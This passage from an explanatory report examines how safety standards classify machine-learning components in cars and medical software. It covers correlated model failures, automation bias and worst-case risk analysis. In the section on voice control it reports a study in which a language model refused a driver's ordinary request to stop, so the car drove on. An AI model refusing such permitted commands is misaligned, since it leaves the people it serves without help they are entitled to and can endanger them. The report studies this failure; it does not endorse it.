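Salay and colleagues reported a similar mismatch in 2017. They checked 34 development techniques that the standard lists for individual software units and concluded that about 40% did not apply to learned components at all. For example, a ban on using one variable name for two purposes is irrelevant to a file of weights. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated how much of the recommended work still applies, giving more weight to the methods that the standard recommends most highly.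 When engineers have a specification but cannot interpret the model, 97% of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26% of the verification methods, such as inspections. These figures concern the work that follows a classification, and they imply that a high ASIL would require the developer of a learned component to carry out many checks that do not fit it.

In 2017 Salay and colleagues also recommended broadening the definition of a hazard to include harm from interactions between people and vehicles in which nothing malfunctions. ISO did something close to this in a separate standard, ISO 21448, publishing a first version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. The standard keeps the old definition of a hazard but replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous". ISO acknowledges in the introduction that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but it kept the two separate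 because they call for different measures, such as tests in many traffic scenarios, restrictions on where the function may operate, and monitoring after sale.

Werling and colleagues dislike the separation because engineers have to keep two sets of documents consistent, and because outside the car industry a sensor that misses a pedestrian is already a functional safety issue. The definition of failure also affects classification, since an analyst who counts only malfunctions as failures will leave out the most likely way for a learned component to hurt someone.

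In December 2024 ISO published a specification for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It contains a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a method for deriving safety requirements for those systems, and a dataset life cycle that includes analysing, verifying and maintaining the data. It also covers components that ISO 21448 leaves out because they do not have to interpret their surroundings, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the specification to a learned component that estimates how much charge a battery holds.

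| Standard | Causes of harm it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in hardware and software | A software bug stops the emergency brake from engaging |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse | The brake mistakes a road sign for a car |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Faults and functional insufficiencies in AI elements | The training data contain too few signs of that kind |

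The steps for datasets go beyond IEC 62304, but ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't help an analyst choose a class, because hazard analysis and risk analysis are outside its scope. The carmaker has to get those results by applying the two older standards. Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already divided the whole vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for each component, and the older standards don't explain how to do this for highly automated cars. Nolte and colleagues likewise find no method for linking the vehicle analysis to a model's performance figures. ISO has since marked ISO 21448 (in October 2025) and ISO/PAS 8800 (by late 2026) for revision.

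### A harmless rating for a part that can cause harm

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), at the chipmaker Qualcomm, show in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* how the two older standards can lead to different conclusions about the same component. They examined a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A learned perception component determines whether the road is suitable, for instance whether it is a divided highway with clear lane markings. If it wrongly classifies a road as suitable, drivers let go of the wheel where they still need to steer.

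The team analysed this wrong activation under two standards. Under ISO 26262 they rated it QM, which is below the ASIL scale, reasoning that the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448 they rated it S2 for severity, meaning severe injuries that people will probably survive, and C2 for controllability. ISO 21448 requires further assessment of any remaining risk with ratings above zero. The team traced one possible cause of the activation to a hidden problem in what the component had learned.

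The severity and controllability ratings were the same in both analyses. In the ASIL table, S2 and C2 lead to QM only if exposure is E2 or lower, so the harmless rating also depended on the situation being uncommon. The researchers then assumed, for the example, that the remaining risk was too high. Their case therefore shows that a QM rating is compatible with a dangerous functional insufficiency, but not how many components are in this position.

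### Why the analyst may not need to know the cause

A defender of failure consequence analysis can accept everything so far and reply that none of it affects how a component is classified. Salay and colleagues themselves made the central argument for this defence. They argued that faults in a learned component may be unusual but can only raise its error rate, meaning that it gives an incorrect output for some inputs. Most software failures take this form, so they concluded that failure analysis is no different for a learned component than for a programmed one.

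The rule that sets the probability of software failure to 1 removes the error rate as well. Let X be the set of situations in which people will use the component, Y the set of outputs it can produce, and s(x, y) the severity of the harm if it produces output y in situation x. The analyst then looks for

worst harm = the maximum of s(x, y) over all x in X and all y in Y

This expression does not include the training data, the weights or the reasons for a mistake. The analyst needs only a complete list of outputs and a good description of the situations. If both are available, it does not matter whether a wrong output comes from a bug, a worn-out chip or a gap in the training set.

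The defence works well for the X-ray list. Whatever happens inside the model, it outputs a score, and the worst score puts an image last. In the worst situation, that image shows a collapsed lung and the patient dies. The two analysts should therefore have imagined the worst possible order, as the expression requires, rather than a shuffled list. The defence also works for the software that recommends one of five drugs, because an analyst can consider all five for each kind of patient.

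Engineers can also restrict a learned component's outputs from outside the component. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system that could in principle steer so hard that no driver could hold the wheel, which calls for ASIL D. A simple limiter on the steering force prevents this, and it needs no cameras or learned components. The worst remaining output is a moderate drift out of the lane, which an attentive driver can easily correct, so the learned part is usually rated QM. The carmaker can then set a tolerable rate for the drift, say one failure in 1,000 hours, and check it on the road without having to predict which lane markings the perception system will misread.

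However, this solution depends on the driver. Once a car allows the driver to look away, a moderate drift can end in a collision, and Werling and colleagues say that the division of labour between limiter and driver no longer works. The limiter still bounds the output, but outputs within that bound can now be dangerous.

### When the component writes text or takes actions

The defence requires a complete list of outputs, which does not exist for a component that writes free text. A language model can produce any sentence, including ones its developers never considered.

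In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover tested Talk2Drive, a public research program that was supposed to have few possible outputs. A speech recogniser transcribes what the driver says, a language model interprets it, and the program turns the model's answer into a command that would control the car, such as changing speed, changing lane or stopping. The researchers spoke 30 standard requests into a laptop, ten each for motorways, intersections and parking, and repeated the test with four language models.

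The models chose the same command as a simple keyword rule in 57% to 70% of cases. This agreement doesn't measure correctness, because the rule is crude. The rule maps "Please speed up" to a change to the left lane, and all four models chose the same command. The responses to a driver who said "Stop here please" at an intersection are more relevant for classification. Three models chose the stop command, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four and the program's default, replied that it could not assist with the request.

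An analyst who checked each permitted command would have missed this failure, because a refusal was not among them. When the model refuses, the car drives on. Late answers were also unlisted, and with Gemini 3 Flash Preview the system once took 105 seconds to respond. In another case, the driver asked to slow down and move right, but the speech recogniser passed Claude Opus 4.5 an empty text, and the model chose a lane change to the left. Feakins and colleagues present these results as proof that such failures can occur, which is enough for failure consequence analysis, although 30 requests are too few to estimate how often they occur.

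Even with a filter that accepts only the permitted commands, somebody has to decide what the car does when the filter rejects an answer. If the car carries on as before, the filter has the same effect as the refusal. If it stops, it may stop in the fast lane of a motorway. How much harm "no valid answer" can do therefore depends on the situation, as with any other output.

A component that writes free text can fail in more ways than one that operates a car's limited set of controls. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to answer patients' messages about appointments. The intended use is harmless, but a patient who asks to move an appointment may also mention chest pain, and the model could reply that the pain can wait until Thursday. An analyst who considered only the intended use might expect the worst output to be a wrong appointment time. The analyst cannot rule out the chest pain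 reply, or any other, by reading the model's weights. Since the worst imaginable reply could kill a patient, the component belongs in class C, and so does every other component that writes freely to patients.

Handwritten software could in principle produce any output if its memory became corrupted, but analysts may reasonably ignore the possibility that a broken appointment program will compose fluent medical advice, because no such advice is stored in it. This reasoning does not apply to a language model, which composes fluent advice when it is working normally.

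The method still classifies such components, but it gives them all the same class, which provides little information about the particular product. To get a more informative result, the manufacturer has to limit the outputs. If the model may only choose among twelve approved replies, a clinician can read all twelve and judge the harm from sending each to the wrong patient. If the component takes actions, such as changing bookings or ordering tests, the manufacturer has to restrict which systems it can reach and what it may do there. The class then depends mainly on these restrictions, just as the steering limiter determined the lane-keeping system's rating.

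### The same accuracy, different patients

The second premise is that an analyst can bound the worst harm from the intended use. An analyst can usually do this for a component with few outputs, but the bound may reveal very little about the harm patients actually face, because both the error rate and the severity vary with the input.

Suppose the hospital with the X-ray list takes 20 urgent X-rays a day. Eighteen come from fixed scanners and two from portable ones, which staff wheel to the beds of patients who are too ill to move. The model gives a high score to 95% of the urgent images, a figure that a manufacturer might well put in a brochure. Among images from fixed scanners it finds 98.9%, and among those from portable scanners only 60%. Suppose also that a delay seriously harms 5% of the patients whose fixed-scanner images the model misses, and 30% of the sicker patients at the bedside.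 All these numbers are invented. Over ten days, they give the following result:

| | Fixed scanners | Portable scanners | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent X-rays | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Share the model finds | 98.9% | 60% | 95% |
| Missed | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Patients seriously harmed, on average | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Four fifths of the misses fall on a tenth of the urgent patients, and so does almost all the harm. Someone who knows only the overall figures would not notice. Averaged over all urgent patients, the chance that a delay does serious harm is 7.5%, and multiplying it by ten misses gives 0.75 patients, less than a third of the true number. The correct calculation goes group by group:

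expected harm = the sum, over all groups, of patients × error rate × chance of harm per error

The shortcut is wrong here because the model makes most of its mistakes on the patients a delay would harm most, rather than evenly across all patients.

A second model might find 94% of urgent images from both kinds of scanner. It would miss 12 patients rather than 10 over ten days, but only 1.2 of them would have been scanned at the bedside, and the average number of patients seriously harmed would fall from 2.5 to 0.9.

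Both models belong in class C if nothing outside the software reduces the risk, because either can miss a collapsed lung. The class does not show that one causes nearly three times as much harm as the other, or that the problem lies with portable scanners. A manufacturer could complete all the class C documents using only the 95% figure.

Improvements also don't change the class. The manufacturer of the first model could exclude portable scanners from the intended use, and hospitals could read those images immediately. On these numbers, the two changes would prevent up to 96% of the serious harm, but the software would remain in class C because a patient with a collapsed lung may also walk to a fixed scanner.

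Carmakers partly account for the situation by rating exposure, but this can make the classification of a learned component less reliable. Lowering the ASIL for rare situations makes sense if a malfunction is equally likely in rare and common ones, as with a broken wire. But learned components tend to err more often in rare situations, because the training data contain fewer examples of them. An analyst who applied an exposure rating to the X-ray list would rate the portable scanners lower because they are uncommon, although they account for eight of the ten misses.

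### How the worst input leads to the top class

Average figures can hide the patients at greatest risk. Classifying components strictly by their worst input protects against the resulting under-classification, but it puts most components in the top class.

A component's class depends on the worst harm across all the situations an analyst lists, so adding a situation can raise the class but never lower it. Suppose that for any one kind of input there is a 2% chance that a wrong output could be fatal, independently of the others. A component with one kind of input then has a 2% chance of reaching the top class, while a component with 100 kinds has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Engineers tend to use learned components where the inputs are too varied for rules, so the lists of situations for these components are long.

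Nearly all the mistakes made by software that transcribes a doctor's dictation are trivial, such as a misspelt street name. But if the doctor dictates a dose, the software may write "fifty" instead of "fifteen", which could be fatal for a frail patient taking certain drugs. An analyst who considers a frail resident in January will likewise find that a failure of the smart thermostat in the European Commission's draft guidelines could be fatal.

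When nearly everything is in class C, the class no longer helps a manufacturer decide where to spend effort. The dictation software and a program that controls a ventilator would need the same documents. In practice, analysts avoid this by leaving out inputs that seem far-fetched. This is sensible, but it requires them to judge probability, which the method was supposed to avoid. That judgement is also harder for learned components, because the inputs that cause failures may look ordinary to a person. A portable X-ray, for example, is not far-fetched, but an analyst could easily fail to list it separately.

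### Weighting errors by what they lead to

Automated driving researchers have developed measures that fall between the average and the worst case. The usual scores count every mistake equally, so missing a parked car 50 metres away in another lane lowers a perception system's score as much as missing a car 10 metres straight ahead. The newer measures weight each mistake by its likely consequences.

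Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, multiply two numbers for each object on the road. The first measures how urgently the car needs to see the object. For another vehicle on a collision course, it is close to 1 if the crash is one second away and close to 0 if it is four seconds away. The second is an estimate of how badly a collision would injure someone, based on statistical models of past accidents. For pedestrians, the injury model uses the car's speed and the person's age. At 50 kilometres an hour, it predicts about a 3% chance of death for a 30-year-old and about 29% for an 80-year-old. An analyst using the ASIL scale would probably give both collisions the same severity rating.

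The team then combines the results so that the worst case counts sixteen times as much as an ordinary one and the second worst four times as much. A system therefore cannot make up for one dangerous miss by detecting many harmless objects. In tests on a dataset of traffic accidents, the score revealed dangerous mistakes that do not show up in the usual measures. Another team could reasonably choose factors other than sixteen and four.

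Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use physical quantities instead of a score. For each object that the perception system misses, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. If the object moves at a constant speed, the formula is

required braking = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

where v is the speed at which the car approaches the object, R is the distance between them and t is the reaction time, which the researchers set at 0.3 seconds. Suppose the car is closing in at ten metres per second. If the object is 50 metres away, the car has to slow down by 1.1 metres per second every second, which passengers would barely notice. At ten metres the figure is 7.1, not far from the limit of 10 that the researchers use for emergency braking. For objects that do not exist, they add up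 how much speed the car would lose by braking for them. In one recording, a tracking program reported a phantom object for 19 seconds, enough to slow the car by 26 kilometres an hour.

Kaul and colleagues applied their measures to two large public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65% and 93% of the perception errors fell below the thresholds they had chosen for a critical error. Most of the errors counted in an ordinary accuracy score would therefore have required little response from the car, and the score does not separate them from the critical minority. The percentages depend on the thresholds and come from recordings, in which no car had to react to the errors. The researchers recommend the measures for finding errors that deserve a closer look, not as a substitute for testing the complete vehicle.

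There is no settled way to assign the weights yet. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes another measure, designed to account for uncertainty in how pedestrians and cyclists move. Gamerdinger and colleagues handle the same uncertainty with a cruder rule, which gives the highest urgency to anyone on foot within about five or six metres of the car.

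The manufacturer of the X-ray list could adapt the idea by recording, for each urgent image the model misses, how many extra minutes the patient waits and how dangerous each minute of delay is with that illness. Eight missed patients at the bedside would then rightly dominate the result. This method still analyzes consequences, but for individual errors instead of the whole component. The manufacturer can do this only after training a model and collecting test images with known diagnoses, and by then the software has normally had its class for a long time.

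## Components that fail together

The third premise of failure consequence analysis is that an analyst can judge the parts of a system separately. IEC 62304 allows this when the manufacturer can show that the parts are segregated, for example through separate memory or processors. The Johner Institute describes the aim as weak coupling. A component depends less on another if it never calls the other's functions. The institute considers separate hardware a particularly strong argument for segregation, because the manufacturer can then treat the two parts as independent software systems.

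Segregation stops one part's failure from spreading to another, but it does not prevent a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail at once for a shared reason. Suppose the maker of the X-ray list buys a second model from another company to check every unread image and page the radiologist if it finds a collapsed lung. The checking model runs on a separate server and shares no memory, processor or code with the ranking model, so a crash of either leaves the other running. But if both companies trained their models on the same public collection of X-rays, with few images from portable scanners, both models may miss the same collapsed lung in a patient X-rayed at the bedside.

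### What separate models can have in common

Many developers start from a base model that someone else has trained on a large general dataset, and train only the last part themselves. In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects errors on medical images. They took 11 public encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a set of features, and trained small output layers on top of them to outline polyps, a heart chamber, brain tumours and two structures in the eye. When two models shared an encoder, or used two sizes from the same release, their image-by-image accuracy correlated at 0.87 to 0.96, depending on the task. For other pairs, the correlation was 0.23 to 0.68.

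Shared training data can have a similar effect even if each company builds its own model from scratch. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes how most models trained on the same data will fail on an input for which those data are unrepresentative. Retraining on the same data does not reduce these errors much, and only more data will.

Shared labels are harder to notice. If the radiologists who labelled a public collection overlooked small collapsed lungs, both models learn to give such images a low score, and a test set labelled by the same radiologists will not reveal the error. Labels can also pass from one product to another. MRSegmentator, a published system that outlines organs, was trained partly on labels produced with the help of another system, TotalSegmentator. On 60 abdominal CT scans, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the two systems' accuracy. Both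 systems also use the same family of network, so the labels may explain only part of the correlation.

### The joint failure rate of two models

The effect of a shared weakness on a pair of models is easy to calculate. Let each model fail on a proportion p of urgent images. If 1 stands for a failure and 0 for a success, each model's result has variance p(1 − p). The correlation r between the two results is their covariance divided by this variance:

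r = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging gives the joint failure rate:

P(both fail) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and r = 0.4, this is 0.0025 + 0.019, or 2.15%. If the models failed independently, r would be zero and the rate would be 0.25%, less than an eighth as much.

Dividing the joint rate by p gives a more useful number for anyone who relies on the check. It is the share of the ranking model's misses that the checking model misses too:

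P(checking model fails, given that the ranking model has failed) = p + r(1 − p)

| Correlation r | Both models miss the image | Share of the ranking model's misses that the checking model catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 1.20% | 76% |
| 0.4 | 2.15% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 3.10% | 38% |
| 1 | 5.00% | 0% |

The problem remains even when the models are more accurate. If both companies reduce their error rate to 1% and the correlation stays at 0.4, the joint rate falls to about 0.4%. But the checking model still misses 41% of the patients whom the ranking model misses, compared with 1% if the failures were independent.

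Two models' failures can also be correlated when the models share no data or code, because some images are harder than others. In the invented hospital with two kinds of scanner, the ranking model misses 1.1% of urgent images from fixed scanners and 40% of those from portable scanners, which produce a tenth of the urgent images. Suppose the checking model has the same two error rates, and the models fail independently on images from the same kind of scanner. Both models then miss 0.9 × 0.011² + 0.1 × 0.4², or 1.6%, of the urgent images, and their failures have a correlation of 0.29. Of the 200 urgent patients in ten days, both models miss about three. A manufacturer who assumed the failures were independent would expect both models to miss one patient every twenty days.

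### A check that earns too low a class

Under IEC 62304, a second, independent software system can count as an external risk control. The manufacturer of the X-ray list therefore assumes that the ranking model has failed and asks how much risk remains with the checking model in place. The checking model's brochure gives a miss rate of 5%, so the manufacturer expects it to overlook one in twenty of the patients the ranking model missed. If the manufacturer's criteria accept up to one in ten, the ranking software is in class A.

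The mistake is to use the 5% figure, which applies to all urgent images, when the check matters only for the images that the ranking model has missed. At a correlation of 0.4, 43% of the patients in those missed images go unnoticed, the remaining risk is far above the company's own limit, and the software belongs in class C. The software can therefore be under-classified even if all the evidence about separate servers is correct.

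A check can catch a much smaller share of the cases another reader missed than of all cases. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, tested three detectors of bleeding in the brain on scans from a Stockholm hospital. One detector found 61% of all the bleeds but only 3 of the 24 that the first radiologist had missed. The best of the three found 17 of those 24.

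Judging the models separately can even make both look harmless. One analyst may put the ranking model in class A because the checking model will raise the alarm if the ranking model fails. Another may put the checking model in class A because the ranking model will already have moved the image to the top of the list. Each argument assumes that the other model works. An auditor would probably notice the circular reasoning if both arguments were in the same file, but here each company writes its own.

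Carmakers have a formal procedure for the same trade, called ASIL decomposition. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) explains that it lets redundant subsystems carry lower ASILs than a single part would need, provided that the subsystems are independent and diverse. For learned components, Salay and Czarnecki point out that engineers can vary both the type of model and the training data. But their example of a voting system trains several types of pedestrian detector on the same data, so the detectors share any gaps in it.

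### Programs written apart that failed together

Engineers encountered this problem long before machine learning, in a technique called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The promised gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a small anti-missile program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked without discussing the task. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

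Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 joint failures. Similar teaching does not explain the excess, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. In one case, more than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the second point between the others or at one end.

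Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. They limited this conclusion to the application they tested and did not reject the technique. Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

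Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Five agents, running 23 models, wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. On the million further inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

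### How often learned models make the same mistakes

These experiments concern programs with a written specification. For learned models, Kim, Garg and colleagues made one of the first large measurements in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They used the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. For every pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% among the 71 models, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models, where most questions had ten options, it was 42% compared with 13%.

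Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. A manufacturer who buys the two best models on the market may therefore get two that make unusually similar errors.

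The supplier's name is an unreliable guide to whether two models will make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others.

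The r in the formula measures how often two models fail together, whether or not they give the same wrong answer, expressed as a correlation. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured r for 15 models from nine providers. It averaged 0.46 on a mixture of mostly easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Pairs from different families also averaged 0.46 and 0.38, so using another provider lowered the correlation very little.

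In medical images, Choi and colleagues counted an outline as a failure if it was roughly in the worst third. By that measure, four models with different encoders were equivalent to between 1.6 and 2.9 independent models, depending on the task. Their formula implies average correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.1 respectively, so a value of 0.4 is realistic for a pair of medical models but far from universal. For chest X-rays, *CheXbreak* (2021) examined ten leading models from different teams and found that features such as patient age and visible support devices helped to predict misclassification. If the same features predict errors in both a ranking model and a checking model, patients X-rayed at the bedside may be among those most at risk.

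Adding more models helps less than the pairwise figures suggest. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them, more than twice the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a test of legal knowledge, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

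For classification, the right measure is the correlation between the models' failures, uncorrected for how difficult each question is. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unrelated models will both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, which can make them look more alike than they are. Much of the apparent correlation disappears once the analysis includes question difficulty. That correction helps show whether models acquired weaknesses from each other, but it doesn't help a patient whose collapsed lung both models miss because the image is difficult.

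### How much diversity helps

The more two models differ, the less their mistakes overlap. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured differences among 38 models by pairing their answers to open-ended prompts and compressing each pair. Two texts with shared patterns compress better together, so poor compression indicates diversity. They then compared the models' mistakes on ten separate benchmarks. On a scale where zero means no more agreement than chance, the score for shared errors fell from 0.167 for the least diverse pairs to 0.086 for the most diverse, about half but still above chance.

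Voting also helped in the experiment with coding agents. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million inputs, and a trio that decided by majority failed on 131. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible trios, and the worst failed 419 times, while the worst single program failed 10,469 times. A vote removes a mistake that only one program makes, but if two of the three make the same mistake, they outvote the correct one.

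A manufacturer can try to make the parts differ more fundamentally by building one of them without machine learning. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, propose this for driverless freight trains. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, and a statistical test has to confirm that they fail independently. The test is sensible because fog may cause both methods to fail. Using neural networks that differ only in their input is less certain to work. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports preliminary results on neural networks for driving and warns against assuming independence even when the networks use different sources of data.

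Such a test is practical for the X-ray list. Among 2,000 urgent images, a ranking model with a 5% error rate misses about 100. The manufacturer can run the checking model on those 100 and count how many it also misses. About five would support independence, and about 43 would indicate a correlation of 0.4. The diagnoses should come from a source that neither model learned from, such as a later CT scan.

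This method does not work for extremely reliable software because joint failures are too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment could justify assuming independence for such software. Learned components in medicine usually fail often enough for a manufacturer to check whether they fail together. But evidence that two models use separate memory and processors does not include this check, and a manufacturer who verifies the second model only on its own will not discover that it fails on the same cases as the first.

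### One defect in every hospital

Copies of a single model are the extreme case because they all give the same image the same score, so r is 1 and the joint failure rate is p. If 400 hospitals like the invented one use the ranking model with the weakness on portable scanners, the model contributes to serious harm for 2.5 patients per hospital every ten days, or about 1,000 patients in total.

The software safety class depends on how badly a failure could injure a patient, not on how many patients it could injure. Software that can kill is in class C, the highest class, whether one clinic uses it or 400 hospitals do. A product that causes only minor injuries stays in class B whether it injures ten people or 100,000.

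If the hospitals used 400 different models with the same error rates, the average number of injured patients would also be 1,000, but a shared model changes how the harm is distributed. Suppose a scanner manufacturer releases an update that slightly alters the contrast of its images, and the ranking model stops detecting collapsed lungs. Every hospital with that scanner and that model loses its protection in the same week. With 400 different models, some would probably still detect collapsed lungs, and the hospitals using them could take patients from the others or at least notice the difference.

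When components fail together, patients also benefit less from going elsewhere. *Monoculture Robust Learning* argues that in any service where people can try another provider, correlated errors leave them far less protected than independent errors would. Kim and colleagues simulated this effect in hiring, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Similarly, if one hospital's software misses a problem on a patient's X-ray, the next hospital may use the same model or one with the same weakness.

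The neglect of scale did not begin with machine learning. Every copy of an ordinary dose calculator with a wrong sign gives the same wrong dose, and the safety classes in IEC 62304 have never depended on the number of installations. A defender of these classes can also argue that sharing a component has advantages, because a manufacturer can combine reports from many hospitals and correct every copy with one update.

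A shared defect is harder to trace and repair when it is learned. When engineers find a wrong sign, they can work out which doses it affects and correct it by changing one line, and other manufacturers can check whether they use the same code. A weakness inherited from a base model or a public dataset may be present in competing products whose makers do not know of the connection, and they cannot use a version number to work out which patients it affects. A company that retrains its model on the same unrepresentative images may well send all 400 hospitals a new version that misses the same patients.

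## How far human review and other outside safeguards may lower a class

The fourth premise of failure consequence analysis is that safeguards outside the software still work when the software fails. A second model may fail on the same images as the first. Human review may also fail, because readers usually see the model's answer before they give their own, and it may change what they notice.

### Which safeguards a manufacturer may count

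Since 2015, when the IEC adopted what it calls a risk-based approach, hardware has no longer been the only safeguard that can lower a class. The Johner Institute's *Software Safety Classes (IEC 62304) versus Levels of Concern (FDA)* lists a physical stopper, a watchdog (a separate component that steps in when the software misbehaves), and a user who presses an emergency stop or responds to a warning. A warning in the instructions for use does not count.

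A monitor inside the same software system does not lower the system's class, because the analyst assumes that the whole system, monitor included, has failed.

Under the 2006 edition, software that implements a safeguard takes the class of the risk it controls. Team-NB considered a control system that could kill a patient and a separate protective system with its own software. Both were class C, even though the protective system itself would probably never cause a death. A manufacturer that relies on a radiologist instead of protective software needs no class C documents for the safeguard, because people have no software safety class. Human review is therefore often the cheapest safeguard for the manufacturer, though not for the hospital, which pays the radiologist.

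The manufacturer still has to show that the safeguard works. An engineer can test a stopper by driving the actuator against it. A radiologist's review is harder to test, because a hospital can easily show that the radiologist looks at every image without showing how many of the model's mistakes the radiologist catches.

The Johner Institute advises manufacturers to derive the external controls from the risk analysis, then set the class, and only then design the architecture. Manufacturers may therefore classify a learned component before training the final model. Nobody can yet test how readers respond to the model's mistakes, so the manufacturer has to assume a figure and check it later.

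### How many findings pass both the model and the reader

On the X-ray list, the radiologist's ordinary reading is a weak safeguard because it may come too late. Suppose the hospital adds a quick review. Soon after each X-ray arrives, a duty radiologist glances at the image and its score, and can move it to the top of the list. The model gives a low score to 5% of urgent findings. In a trial without the model, the duty radiologist overlooked 10% of urgent findings. The share that gets past both is

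P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(reader misses, given that the model has missed)

If the reader's mistakes are independent of the model's, the reader misses 10% of the urgent findings that the model called normal, so 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of urgent findings get past both. If the reader instead misses 40% of the findings that the model called normal, 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% get past both. In the hypothetical hospital with 200 urgent X-rays in ten days, the model misses ten patients, and the reader then misses one of them in the first case and four in the second.

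As with a checking model, only the second factor matters for the software safety class. If the manufacturer again accepts up to one failure in ten, a figure of 10% puts the software in class A and a figure of 40% leaves it in class C, even though the model, the hospital and the possible harm are the same.

The reader's miss rate can rise from 10% to 40% for two reasons. The images that the model misses may be harder for everyone, as with two models. The model's low score may also influence the reader through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer. To separate these effects, researchers have to show the same images to readers with and without the model's answer.

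A manufacturer should not test readers with a model that always fails, even though the classification assumes that failure is certain. If the model were wrong about every image, readers would soon ignore it and catch nearly everything. Readers come to trust a model when it is usually right. Suppose an improved model misses only 2% of urgent findings, but readers now trust it so much that they overlook 60% of its misses. The share of urgent findings missed by both the model and the readers falls from 2% with the earlier model to 1.2%. Patients are safer, but the manufacturer's argument for class A is weaker because readers catch a smaller share of the model's misses.

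### Readers who saw a wrong answer

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. In this 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

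| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The size of the effect does not apply to a clinic, because the researchers made up the suggestions, nearly a third of them were wrong in the main set, and no patient depended on the result. The researchers also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so the comparison does not show how the readers would have done without suggestions.

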